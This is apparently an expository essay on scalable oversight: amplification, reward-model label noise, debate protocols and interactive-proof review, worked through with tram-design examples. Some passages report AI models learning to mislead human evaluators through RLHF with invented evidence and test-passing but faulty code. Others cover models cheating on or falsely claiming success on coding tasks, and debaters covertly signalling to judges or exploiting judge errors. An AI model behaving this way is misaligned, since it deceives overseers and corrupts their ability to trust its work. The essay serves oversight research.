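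Christiano made a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward for any action changes by at most about 0.01. A tram design that would flood the depot might deserve 0 and a sound one 0.9. Even with these failures, the first averages at most 0.01 and the second at least 0.89, so the agent still learns to prefer the sound design. Only actions whose deserved rewards differ by about 0.01 or less could be ranked in the wrong order.

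A model that imitates the overseer's individual judgments is not protected from the overseer's occasional errors. If the overseer approves the flooding design one time in a hundred, a faithful imitation does too, and these failures accumulate when other models rely on it. Christiano therefore considered reliability amplification necessary for schemes based on imitation. An imitator that always gave the overseer's most common verdict would drop these failures, much as a very large vote would.

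The figure of 0.01 assumes that the overseer has a small chance of failing on each question. An overseer who always fails on 1% of questions and never on the others has the same average error rate, but the reward on those questions can be wrong by a full point. Christiano also noted that an agent might need extra protection if its training isn't precise enough to act on small differences in reward. He funded a project to add overseer errors to the code from the algorithmic experiments and measure their effect on failure rates, but the researcher left the field after only preliminary tests.

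### Reversing some of the labels

In an experiment separate from the one on choice blindness, Wu measured how much random error in its training labels a reward model can tolerate. He swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of 160,800 comparisons of replies from Anthropic's assistant. He then trained two models of different sizes on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels.

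He measured pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply the higher score, and the reward margin, the average difference between the two scores. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For the larger model, which has 2 billion, halving the margin took swapping 32.6%. Accuracy changed much less. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped.

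Wu trained his models with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which helps explain why the two measures behave so differently. If a share p of people prefer reply A to reply B, a perfectly trained reward model gives A a margin over B of

ln(p / (1 − p))

Swapping a random share s of the labels changes the observed share from p to p′, where

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

As long as s is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of one half as p, so the better reply keeps its lead but the lead shrinks. If 90% of people prefer A, the margin is 2.2. Swapping 18.75% of the labels reduces the observed share to 75% and halves the margin to 1.1. In closer comparisons, halving the margin requires swapping up to 25% of the labels. A halved margin is therefore roughly what random errors should produce, and it doesn't mean the model has lost half its ability to pick the better reply. The calculation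 can't explain the larger model's 32.6%, which Wu attributes to its greater capacity.

Real reward models are trained on limited data, so random errors also do some lasting damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the unswapped labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. The random errors also weakened the evidence about quality, which led the models to rely more on length, a simple cue, and so introduced a systematic error. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

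Which labels are wrong also matters. In another test, Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the closest ones nearly destroyed it. The smaller model reversed its order on 40% of test pairs after the closest pairs were swapped, compared with 23% after the clearest were. Wu attributes this to close comparisons contributing disproportionately to what the model learns.

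This result is worrying because people probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. But Wu reversed all of those pairs, while annotators who couldn't tell two replies apart would be right about half the time by chance, which would do less harm. A feature that misled nearly all annotators, such as a confident tone, could come closer to Wu's test.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reveal such problems, especially if those comparisons contain the same mistakes. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated AI responses. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

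### Choosing the highest score

Developers use reward models both to predict what people would prefer and to choose among answers. Choosing the answer with the highest score favors answers whose scores are too high.

Suppose a system proposes 100 tram designs that are all worth 60 points, and a reviewer scores each with random error that has a standard deviation of 10. Each score has a 0.69% chance of being more than 2.46 standard deviations above the average, so the chance that at least one of the 100 is that high is 1 − 0.9931¹⁰⁰, or about one half. On average, the highest-scoring design's error is 2.5 standard deviations, so it scores about 85 although it is worth no more than the others.

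Choosing the highest score did no harm here, because every design was worth 60. If the designs differ in quality, it helps. Suppose their true values also have a standard deviation of 10. The winner then has an average score of about 95 and an average true value of about 78. Its score is too high, but the design is still much better than one picked at random. A fresh panel with independent errors would give it about 78, which would reveal the overestimate.

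The danger comes from errors that a fresh panel would repeat. Suppose one design in a thousand has a serious fault that reviewers always mistake for a strength, so the design gets the top score every time. The table shows how often the highest-scoring design has this fault, alongside the exaggeration when all the designs are equally good and the errors are random.

| Designs to choose from | Exaggeration from random error, in standard deviations | Chance that the winner has the hidden fault |
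|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 99.995% |

The reviewers are wrong about only 0.1% of designs however many they compare, but with 10,000 designs they almost always choose a faulty one. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without a list of candidates, because each time the system happens to produce the fault, the high reward makes it more likely to do so again.

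A trained reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so any error left over from noisy labels repeats, and a system can exploit it.

Wu tested selection by generating 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and using his reward models to choose the best. He judged the choices with a model trained on the unswapped labels. When half of the training labels had been swapped, so that they contained no information about quality, the choices were no better than random. But the faulty model's scores for its choices still rose as the number of replies grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

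One way to limit the damage is quantilization, which means choosing at random from, say, the highest-scoring tenth of the designs instead of taking the top one. Even if every faulty design is in that tenth, the chance of choosing one rises only tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. However, quantilization gives up some of the benefit of searching for the best design. Christiano thought such limits might help, but he still wanted to remove the underlying weaknesses, because searching many actions for the highest score is so useful that developers will need it to be safe.

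### Ordinary questions and the questions that training produces

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, makes a related distinction about error rates. Saying that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions means little without specifying which questions. They could be the questions people normally receive, which he calls the natural distribution, or the ones that trained debaters put to the judge, which he calls the induced distribution. He considers the two extremely different.

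For example, people might misjudge 1% of ordinary questions about tram designs, with nearly all the errors on questions about how a delay in one contract affects another. If two debaters learn that the judge is unreliable on such questions, and one of them benefits from the errors, that debater could keep steering debates to those questions. The judge might then be wrong most of the time while being as competent as before.

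The error rate can rise in proportion to how much training changes the mix of questions. If no question becomes more than r times as common as before, then

error rate after training ≤ r × ε

If the average error rate ε is 1%, a fivefold increase in how often some questions appear can raise the error rate to as much as 5%, and a hundredfold increase can raise it to as much as 100%. A low average error rate therefore gives no protection by itself. The agreement rates and accuracy figures from studies of ordinary annotators describe only the mix of questions in those studies.

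Developers can see the induced questions, because the trained agents produce them, and could pay a larger team to answer a sample of them carefully. They would need new samples as training continued, since a new version of the system might produce different questions. The natural distribution can be harder to determine, because nobody has a complete record of what people are normally asked. Irving has proposed a debate rule that tolerates some errors in unknown places, but it also depends on which distribution is used to count them.

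### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would lead a model to find people's weak points without being told to deceive them. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model trains against a reward that stands in for human judgment. Earlier studies had often produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by instructing them to deceive.

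The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The correct answers to the reading questions were already known from several people who had worked without a time limit. Automatic tests, an average of 34 per problem, determined whether the programs were correct.

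For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. The other was trained specifically for the task, on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of passage. They had too little data to train a reward model for programming, so they gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

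Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
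| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up by 18.3 points |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its figures don't reflect changes in which questions the model could answer. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. Adding more evaluators and taking a majority vote would probably have made the verdicts worse.

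After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent arguments that contained subtle mistakes. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed on other inputs. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance here, although in earlier work it had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

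The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because a program earned no extra reward for passing more than the two simplest tests. Still, that reward realistically imitated a hurried judge. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness. The reading result with the general reward is stronger evidence that ordinary preference data can cause the problem.

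The evidence is also old. The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, and the evaluators might have caught more mistakes if they had been given more than a few minutes. A more capable model may get the answer right more often, and so argue for fewer wrong answers, but its arguments for those wrong answers would probably be better.

Later research supports parts of this explanation but does not repeat the experiment. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated several language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can increase without improving its answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to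 hear.

However, people don't accept everything an assistant tells them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that an assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. An assistant that knows the truth would therefore gain more approval by telling it. But when it doesn't know the answer, a confident guess would still persuade people about half the time if it were false.

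Those participants received no feedback on their answers. In a condition where people did get feedback, their reliance on unhelpful written hints fell from 29% to 4%. People at the nodes of an amplification tree would rarely get such feedback, because nobody would know the right answers to most of their questions.

### Mistakes that survive review

Training for human approval can also affect which mistakes remain. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about plans for AI agents to do much of the research on making AI safe. Agents and human researchers would study whether the next agent is likely to scheme, then combine their results into a safety assessment. If the assessment were good enough, developers would release that agent and use it to assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail even if no agent tried to sabotage the work, because training for human approval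 would concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training removes exactly those 90, ten remain and the reviewers catch none. The work contains far fewer mistakes than before and the same number of undetected ones. But a review that finds nothing no longer shows that the work is sound, and the reviewers' old success rate of 90% would greatly overstate their ability to catch the remaining mistakes.

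Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that their models made about as many mistakes after training as before, but evaluators missed more of them. So training had made some of the remaining mistakes more convincing, not just removed the obvious ones.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors that reviewers miss. AI agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents also produce research quickly, which pressures reviewers to hurry. If agents begin to design the measures others use to judge safety, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

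Correct pieces of research can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were mistaken would be about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. The person at the top of the tree would have to know which papers share assumptions, and might not learn this from reading each one separately.

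Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses. Other sciences often correct their mistakes when later experiments fail, but a developer can't safely discover a wrong assessment by releasing a dangerous agent. Their evidence that AI makes matters worse is still limited. They cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on 29%. Many errors like these are still relatively easy to catch. They predict that errors will become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to check. They propose testing this by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with an agent's help, tries to find them.

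### Questions too simple to mislead

Christiano proposed security amplification to address exploitable errors. His reliability scheme, in which several agents vote, can deal with a person who occasionally behaves badly by chance, but not with an input that misleads everyone, which he called an attack. If a clever argument would persuade one copy of Christiano to sabotage a project, he wrote, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. Security amplification is meant to combine many copies into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy.

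His argument goes as follows.

1. Assign every question a level of complexity.
2. Break each question into simpler ones, and continue until the pieces are too simple to divide.
3. If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than those pieces, nobody in the group ever sees an attack.
4. Any attack on the whole group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one person.
5. Train a model to imitate the group, build a new group from copies of that model, and repeat.

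To measure complexity, Christiano imagined a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that this person produces question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

Each extra unit, or bit, halves the chance that the question appears, so a 20-bit attack would turn up about once in a million random questions. The same scale can measure how hard a system searches for weak points. Choosing the best of 100 answers applies less than 7 bits of selection, while long training may apply far more.

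Subquestions are simpler than the original question on this measure if they could have come from many different questions. Someone asked how high the river rises in a bad year can't tell whether the main question is about flood risk, insurance or the site of the depot. Christiano calculated that, if each question has N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent question as long as the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of the questions that could have led to it. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

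The scheme also requires simple questions to be safe. Christiano felt fairly safe in assuming that 100 million random questions (about 27 bits) would not include an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and quite unsafe in assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He proposed testing whether simple questions are safe by having teams search for attacks. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, well short of 100 million, but he expected a deliberate search to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would. These judgments were intuitions, and he reported no such search.

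Christiano hoped to divide even the input among copies of an agent, so that no copy had to read all of it, a method he called meta-execution. Suppose an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". A different copy could look at each word and answer questions about its meaning, and others could work out the meaning of the sentence from those answers without seeing the whole phrase. For a misleading argument, different copies could check whether each conclusion followed from its premises without relying on their impression of the whole. Christiano later added that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

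### Objections to security amplification

In a 2018 post called *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Two of the three winning entries are directly relevant to security amplification.

Eric Langlois argued that a group can be vulnerable even if each person in it is safe. A system that can answer general questions by passing messages between its parts is probably Turing-complete, so a suitable input could make it carry out any computation. He compared this to a hacking method in which the attacker makes a program run fragments of its own code in a harmful order, without adding any new code. Similarly, a carefully arranged tram proposal might lead honest engineers through harmless questions to a conclusion the attacker had chosen. William Saunders added that splitting such an input into small pieces might make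 it harder to notice, because nobody would see enough of it to become suspicious.

Langlois also warned that people would be tempted to use an amplification tree for search. They could ask what would happen after each possible action, ask how good the result would be, and choose the action with the highest score. If people misjudge some results, this again favors actions whose results they overrate, now inside the system that was supposed to supervise the search.

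Christiano had accepted that a translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly, because much of a translator's skill works only on complete sentences. In a discussion that won $5,000, Wei Dai argued that knowing how to be helpful may be the same kind of skill. People who see only fragments of a request might take it too literally and fail to notice what the user would object to. In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank because it fails to account for the user's moral objection.

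Christiano thought the bank example showed a failure of competence rather than intent, which a reasonably capable agent would probably avoid. He was willing to lose some abilities at first because a large group might recover them from outside sources, much as a poor translator can consult a dictionary. Dai replied that learning from other people raises the same difficulty, since the AI may mislead them if it shows them large questions and may not learn what they know if it shows them small ones.

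Ought's film-review experiment is some evidence that small questions aren't automatically safe. Its judges overlooked missing evidence even in short steps, although no trained system had searched for the steps most likely to mislead them.

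## Can an oversight protocol tolerate judges who err?

A debate can tolerate judges whose answers vary at random if small changes in those answers have little effect on the final result. Theorists proved this in 2023 and have since shown that an argument's sensitivity to errors in its parts determines how many human judgments are needed to check it. Errors that recur on the same questions are a harder problem. Geoffrey Irving has proposed a debate rule that would tolerate some of them, but the rule depends on an error rate that may be impossible to measure. Another approach removes the second debater and has one fallible person make repeated checks.

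### A long computation with a human inside

Debate theory treats a hard question as a long computation that consults a person, the human oracle, at some of its steps.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep the randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their findings. A computer can do the statistics, but the oracle has to judge whether a study has a clear flaw.

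Carrying out the whole procedure with people could take thousands of judgments. In a debate, two AI systems predict those judgments instead. One, Alice, defends an answer, and the other, Bob, disputes it. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, Alice would write out every step, Bob would point to one he thought was wrong, and a person would check her work by judging only that step. The number of human judgments would stay the same however long the procedure was.

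The method is "doubly efficient" because it needs few human judgments and an honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem. The honest debater has the advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, both debaters must predict human judgments very accurately, and the researchers acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this.

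In this model, the right answer is whatever the full procedure would conclude, given how people actually answer. If 75% of people would call a sound study flawed, the debate reproduces their mistake. The model therefore allows judges' answers to vary, but it includes no independent truth that could make those answers wrong.

### Small errors over many steps

When people's answers vary, Alice states a probability at each step, such as a 75% chance that a person would call this study flawed. If Bob accepts it, the debaters each contribute a random number, and the sum determines the outcome of the step, so neither can control it. If Bob objects, the verifier asks many people the question. Alice loses if the share who call the study flawed is too far from 75%.

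A sample only estimates the share, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies, and these can add up. Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps and returns "yes" only if nobody objects at any of them. If people never object, the answer is always yes. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an objection, the probability of a yes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points per step lowers it by about 63 points.

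Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be K-Lipschitz. Let H be the human oracle and H′ any other oracle. The condition is

change in the probability of a final yes < K × largest difference between H and H′ on any question

In the example above, K is about 1,000, the number of steps. If the computation instead asks 1,000 questions and follows the majority answer, and 90% of people would say yes to each question, K is only about 2.3, because the result hardly changes until that 90% falls close to 50%.

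To keep the effect on the final answer small, the verifier must measure the disputed share to within roughly 1/K. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the verifier needs a number of answers proportional to K². With enough answers, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that rate further. Proof-checking software has also verified a version of this theorem.

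In the published protocol, the verifier collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question even when K is 1, to detect a discrepancy of a sixth of a percentage point. When K is 10, it collects about two billion. A practical version could probably use smaller constants, but the required sample would still grow with K². If any single objection can decide the outcome, K is as large as the number of steps, and settling one dispute takes more human answers than carrying out the whole computation.

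The allowance for sampling error also gives Alice some freedom in the probabilities she reports. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who shifts every reported probability slightly in one direction. When K is 1, she can shift each by up to 0.04 percentage points, and her chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the full computation would output yes.

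A debater can use these shifts to tell the judges something outside the debate's topic. In Holland and colleagues' example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe selects evidence suggesting that poor maintenance caused the damage. The information conveyed grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. For shifts as small as 0.04 points, a clear signal would take on the order of six million steps.

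What judges learn in one debate could influence their later judgments, although this result does not show that they would reach wrong verdicts. The verifier can't forbid such small shifts while human answers remain noisy. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average discrepancy over many recent steps, as well as the discrepancy at one step. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so a check over 100 steps can detect a consistent shift a tenth as large as a one-step check can. The verifier then has to sample human answers for all 100 steps.

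### Stable and sensitive decompositions

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a hard question, that argument may be far too long to write out. In a recursive debate, Alice only splits her claim into subclaims. The debaters then split one of those, and repeat this until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge directly.

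Recursive debate has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice says that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Alice and her opponent, Bob, that she is wrong, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false, but he can't tell which one to challenge.

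Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, changes Bob's task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it as follows.

1. Alice answers the question and splits it into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until a human judges the last one.

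Alice gains points when Bob's next estimates, or the human's verdict, show that he was wrong in the direction she named. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can find it, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low, so she gains little. If she repeats this at the next level, his estimate will be off by about one percentage point.

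But Bob can also use low estimates against a sound argument. If the argument needs every subclaim to be true, slight doubts about each can add up to serious doubt about the whole. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable decomposition. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

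Suppose the question is whether the tram line will stay within budget. Alice could argue that each of nine cost items will stay within its allowance, or that most of nine similar tram lines kept to their budgets. The table shows how often the conclusion would be wrong if each subanswer had a 5% chance of error.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Conclusion wrong, independent errors | Conclusion wrong, worst case |
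|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine cost items will stay within their allowances | 1 | 9 | 37% | 45% |
| Most of nine similar lines kept to budget, because five did | 1 | 5 | 19% | 25% |
| Most of nine similar lines kept to budget, because seven did | 3 | 2.3 | 0.3% | 12% |

For a majority, ρ is the number of supporting subclaims divided by the number that would have to be false to change the result. In the last row, it is 7/3. Errors do the most damage there if they always occur in groups of three. Each of the seven supporting subclaims can be false at most 5% of the time, so these groups can occur at most 5% × 7/3, or about 12%, of the time. In the first row, every wrong subanswer does harm, as in the amplification trees whose errors multiplied at each level.

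Alice can't always choose the stable argument. Evidence from other tram lines is less fragile but also less direct, because those lines may have had easier ground or better contractors. A mathematical proof may have no stable version, since one false step ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might leave mathematical steps to proof-checking software and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

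Their main theorem bounds Alice's average reward after a debate with d levels. If she can answer every subquestion and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she can get at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by answering honestly. If she answers only a fraction a of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average reward to about a/ρ^(d+1) with a moderate amount of extra computing power. She therefore does best by answering almost all questions correctly, provided that Bob can adapt to her strategy.

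If Alice's decomposition is unstable, she may lose even when she is right. That makes the system less useful, but it doesn't help her win with false claims. The guarantee applies to her average over many questions, so she could still win some debates she should lose.

The incentive to be honest can be tiny. With three levels, Alice's guaranteed reward is about 1/30 when ρ is 7/3, but 1/6,561 when ρ is 9. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 134 million when q is 9. The theorem is therefore most useful when each question has only a few subclaims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that three of the researchers found and corrected.

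### Challenging an argument for being too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument's sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one.

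Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Suppose Alice says that seven of nine similar tram lines kept to their budgets. If her conclusion that most did is false, at least three of those seven claims must be false. If Bob picks one of the seven at random, he has a 3/7 chance of finding a false one, which is 1/ρ. After three levels like this, he has a (3/7)³, or 7.9%, chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge. Repeating the debate 37 times gives a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once.

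If all nine subclaims must be true at each level, the chance of catching Alice in a single debate falls to 1/729. A 95% chance of catching her would take about 2,200 debates, even though the tree has only 729 claims at the bottom.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob therefore doesn't have to adapt to Alice's strategy, which should make training easier.

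Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every node of a tree with d levels, and each question at the bottom is different, any method that reaches the right conclusion with probability 1 − δ needs at least

(1 − 2δ) × ρ^d

human answers. For the 729 claims above, 95% reliability would require at least 656 answers. An honest Bob who helps the verifier doesn't change this limit.

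The limit depends on the assumption that human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask. Some methods for checking computations avoid such limits by using the program's internal details, but nobody can inspect a person's judgment that way. Li and colleagues think those methods are unlikely to carry over to people, though a weaker relaxation of the black-box assumption might still help.

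Both recent protocols treat the human's answer at the bottom as fixed and correct. Some arithmetic shows what random mistakes would do. If the person errs 1% of the time, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 37 debates 31% of the time, so the verifier can no longer reject her after a single loss. It would have to count losses instead. If the person errs with probability e, the loss rates of a dishonest and an honest Alice differ by

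(1 − 2e) / ρ^d

For the seven-of-nine argument with three levels, about 100 debates would distinguish the two with a 2% chance of error either way when e is 1%. It would take about 840 debates when e is 16%, the rate implied by the agreement between labelers and researchers on summaries. With random error, the protocol therefore needs more debates but can still distinguish the two, so long as the error rate is known, is the same for every question and stays below one half.

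But repetition can't correct a mistake that people make every time, and Alice could build her argument on one.

### Overruling a fraction of the human's answers

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some questions. In 2025 Irving proposed a rule for this case that gives Bob a limited right to overrule the human.

1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he distrusts people's answers.
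2. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each comes up.
3. If the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other.

Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows in advance which ones. If Alice's case depends on those mistakes, Bob can overrule exactly those answers. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of questions. Her case would probably fail if it rested on one kind of question about drainage, because Bob could overrule every answer of that kind. Independent support from surveys, past floods and the depot's insurance records would make it harder to overturn.

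Bob can't write down his decision for every possible question, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, named Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question for the human comes up, the debaters ask Cliff whether to reject the answer, then reset him so that his decisions can't depend on earlier ones. The verifier also tries Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers.

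This means Cliff has to know from the start which answers to distrust. Irving thought this could be very hard, and he was also unsure how much of the guarantee would still hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

Wei Dai raised two objections. The first was that experiments can't establish ε, because for many of the questions people would have to answer, there is no source of correct answers to check theirs against.

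Dai's second objection was that Bob might be able to overrule every relevant answer. He imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with the human replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a program will eventually stop. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob could overrule every one that matters to the debate. Alice would then win only if she could prove her claim without the oracle. This assumes that Bob chooses which answers to overrule after hearing the main question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

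The tram line could raise the same problem. If only 50 in every million questions that people normally answer concern it, an ε of 0.005% would let Bob overrule them all. Measuring ε over the questions that arise in debates about the tram would prevent this. But trained debaters choose those questions, which can differ greatly from the ones people normally answer, so it would be harder to assume that people get only a few of them wrong.

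On measuring ε, Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers. If developers also knew how often each question came up, which he considered hard, they could compare ordinary answers with the teams' answers to get some idea of ε. Or they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. He said the second option was not "amazing", but he expected other safety settings to need similar compromises.

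A larger team would probably catch mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but would miss any misconception it shared with ordinary judges. Raising ε until the work starts to get worse would show how much distrust the system can tolerate, but not whether people's true error rate is below that level.

### One reviewer and repeated checks

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instead assume that a claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, and that the human reviewer may make mistakes. A language model defends the claim with no second debater to oppose it, and the reviewer chooses which details to check.

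In the main example, a model produces a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer writes a complete list of requirements, such as "no speaker has two sessions at once", then draws one at random and checks it against the records. If a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, a correct check of that requirement exposes the conflict, whatever the model replies.

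Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correct check, and c the lowest probability that the reviewer carries out the check correctly. A false claim fails if the reviewer checks correctly and the check exposes it, so its chance of passing is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. They reject it as soon as a check fails, or if they run out of checks.

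Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to everything the reviewer has done. For a false claim, each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise reduces it to zero. The score therefore can't grow on average. Since it starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

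Random checks are a poor way to find one conflict in a long schedule. With 100 requirements and a reviewer who never errs, q is 99%, and the rule needs 459 passed checks to reduce δ to 1%. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time, it needs 510. Going through the whole list once would take only 100 checks. A claim that all 100 requirements hold is as sensitive as a claim can be, so this is the same difficulty that Alice's nine cost items created in a debate.

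The method works much better when each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication, for instance, misses a wrong product at most half the time. Suppose each check passes a false claim 50% of the time and a true one 97% of the time, allowing for the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer accepts only claims that pass every check, the results are as follows.

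| Checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 91% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 86% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 74% |

Every extra check halves the chance of accepting a false claim, but it also gives a true claim another opportunity to fail, either because the model replies inadequately or because the reviewer makes a mistake. If the model replies adequately 98% of the time and the reviewer then checks correctly 99% of the time, a true claim passes about 97% of checks.

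In this simplified case, allowing one failure would work better than Zhang and colleagues' rule, which rejects a claim at the first failure. A reviewer who made ten checks and accepted claims that passed at least nine would accept 1.1% of false claims and 97% of true ones. Zhang and colleagues' rule makes sense if a failure proves the claim false, but it rejects many true claims if the reviewer can fail a claim by misreading something.

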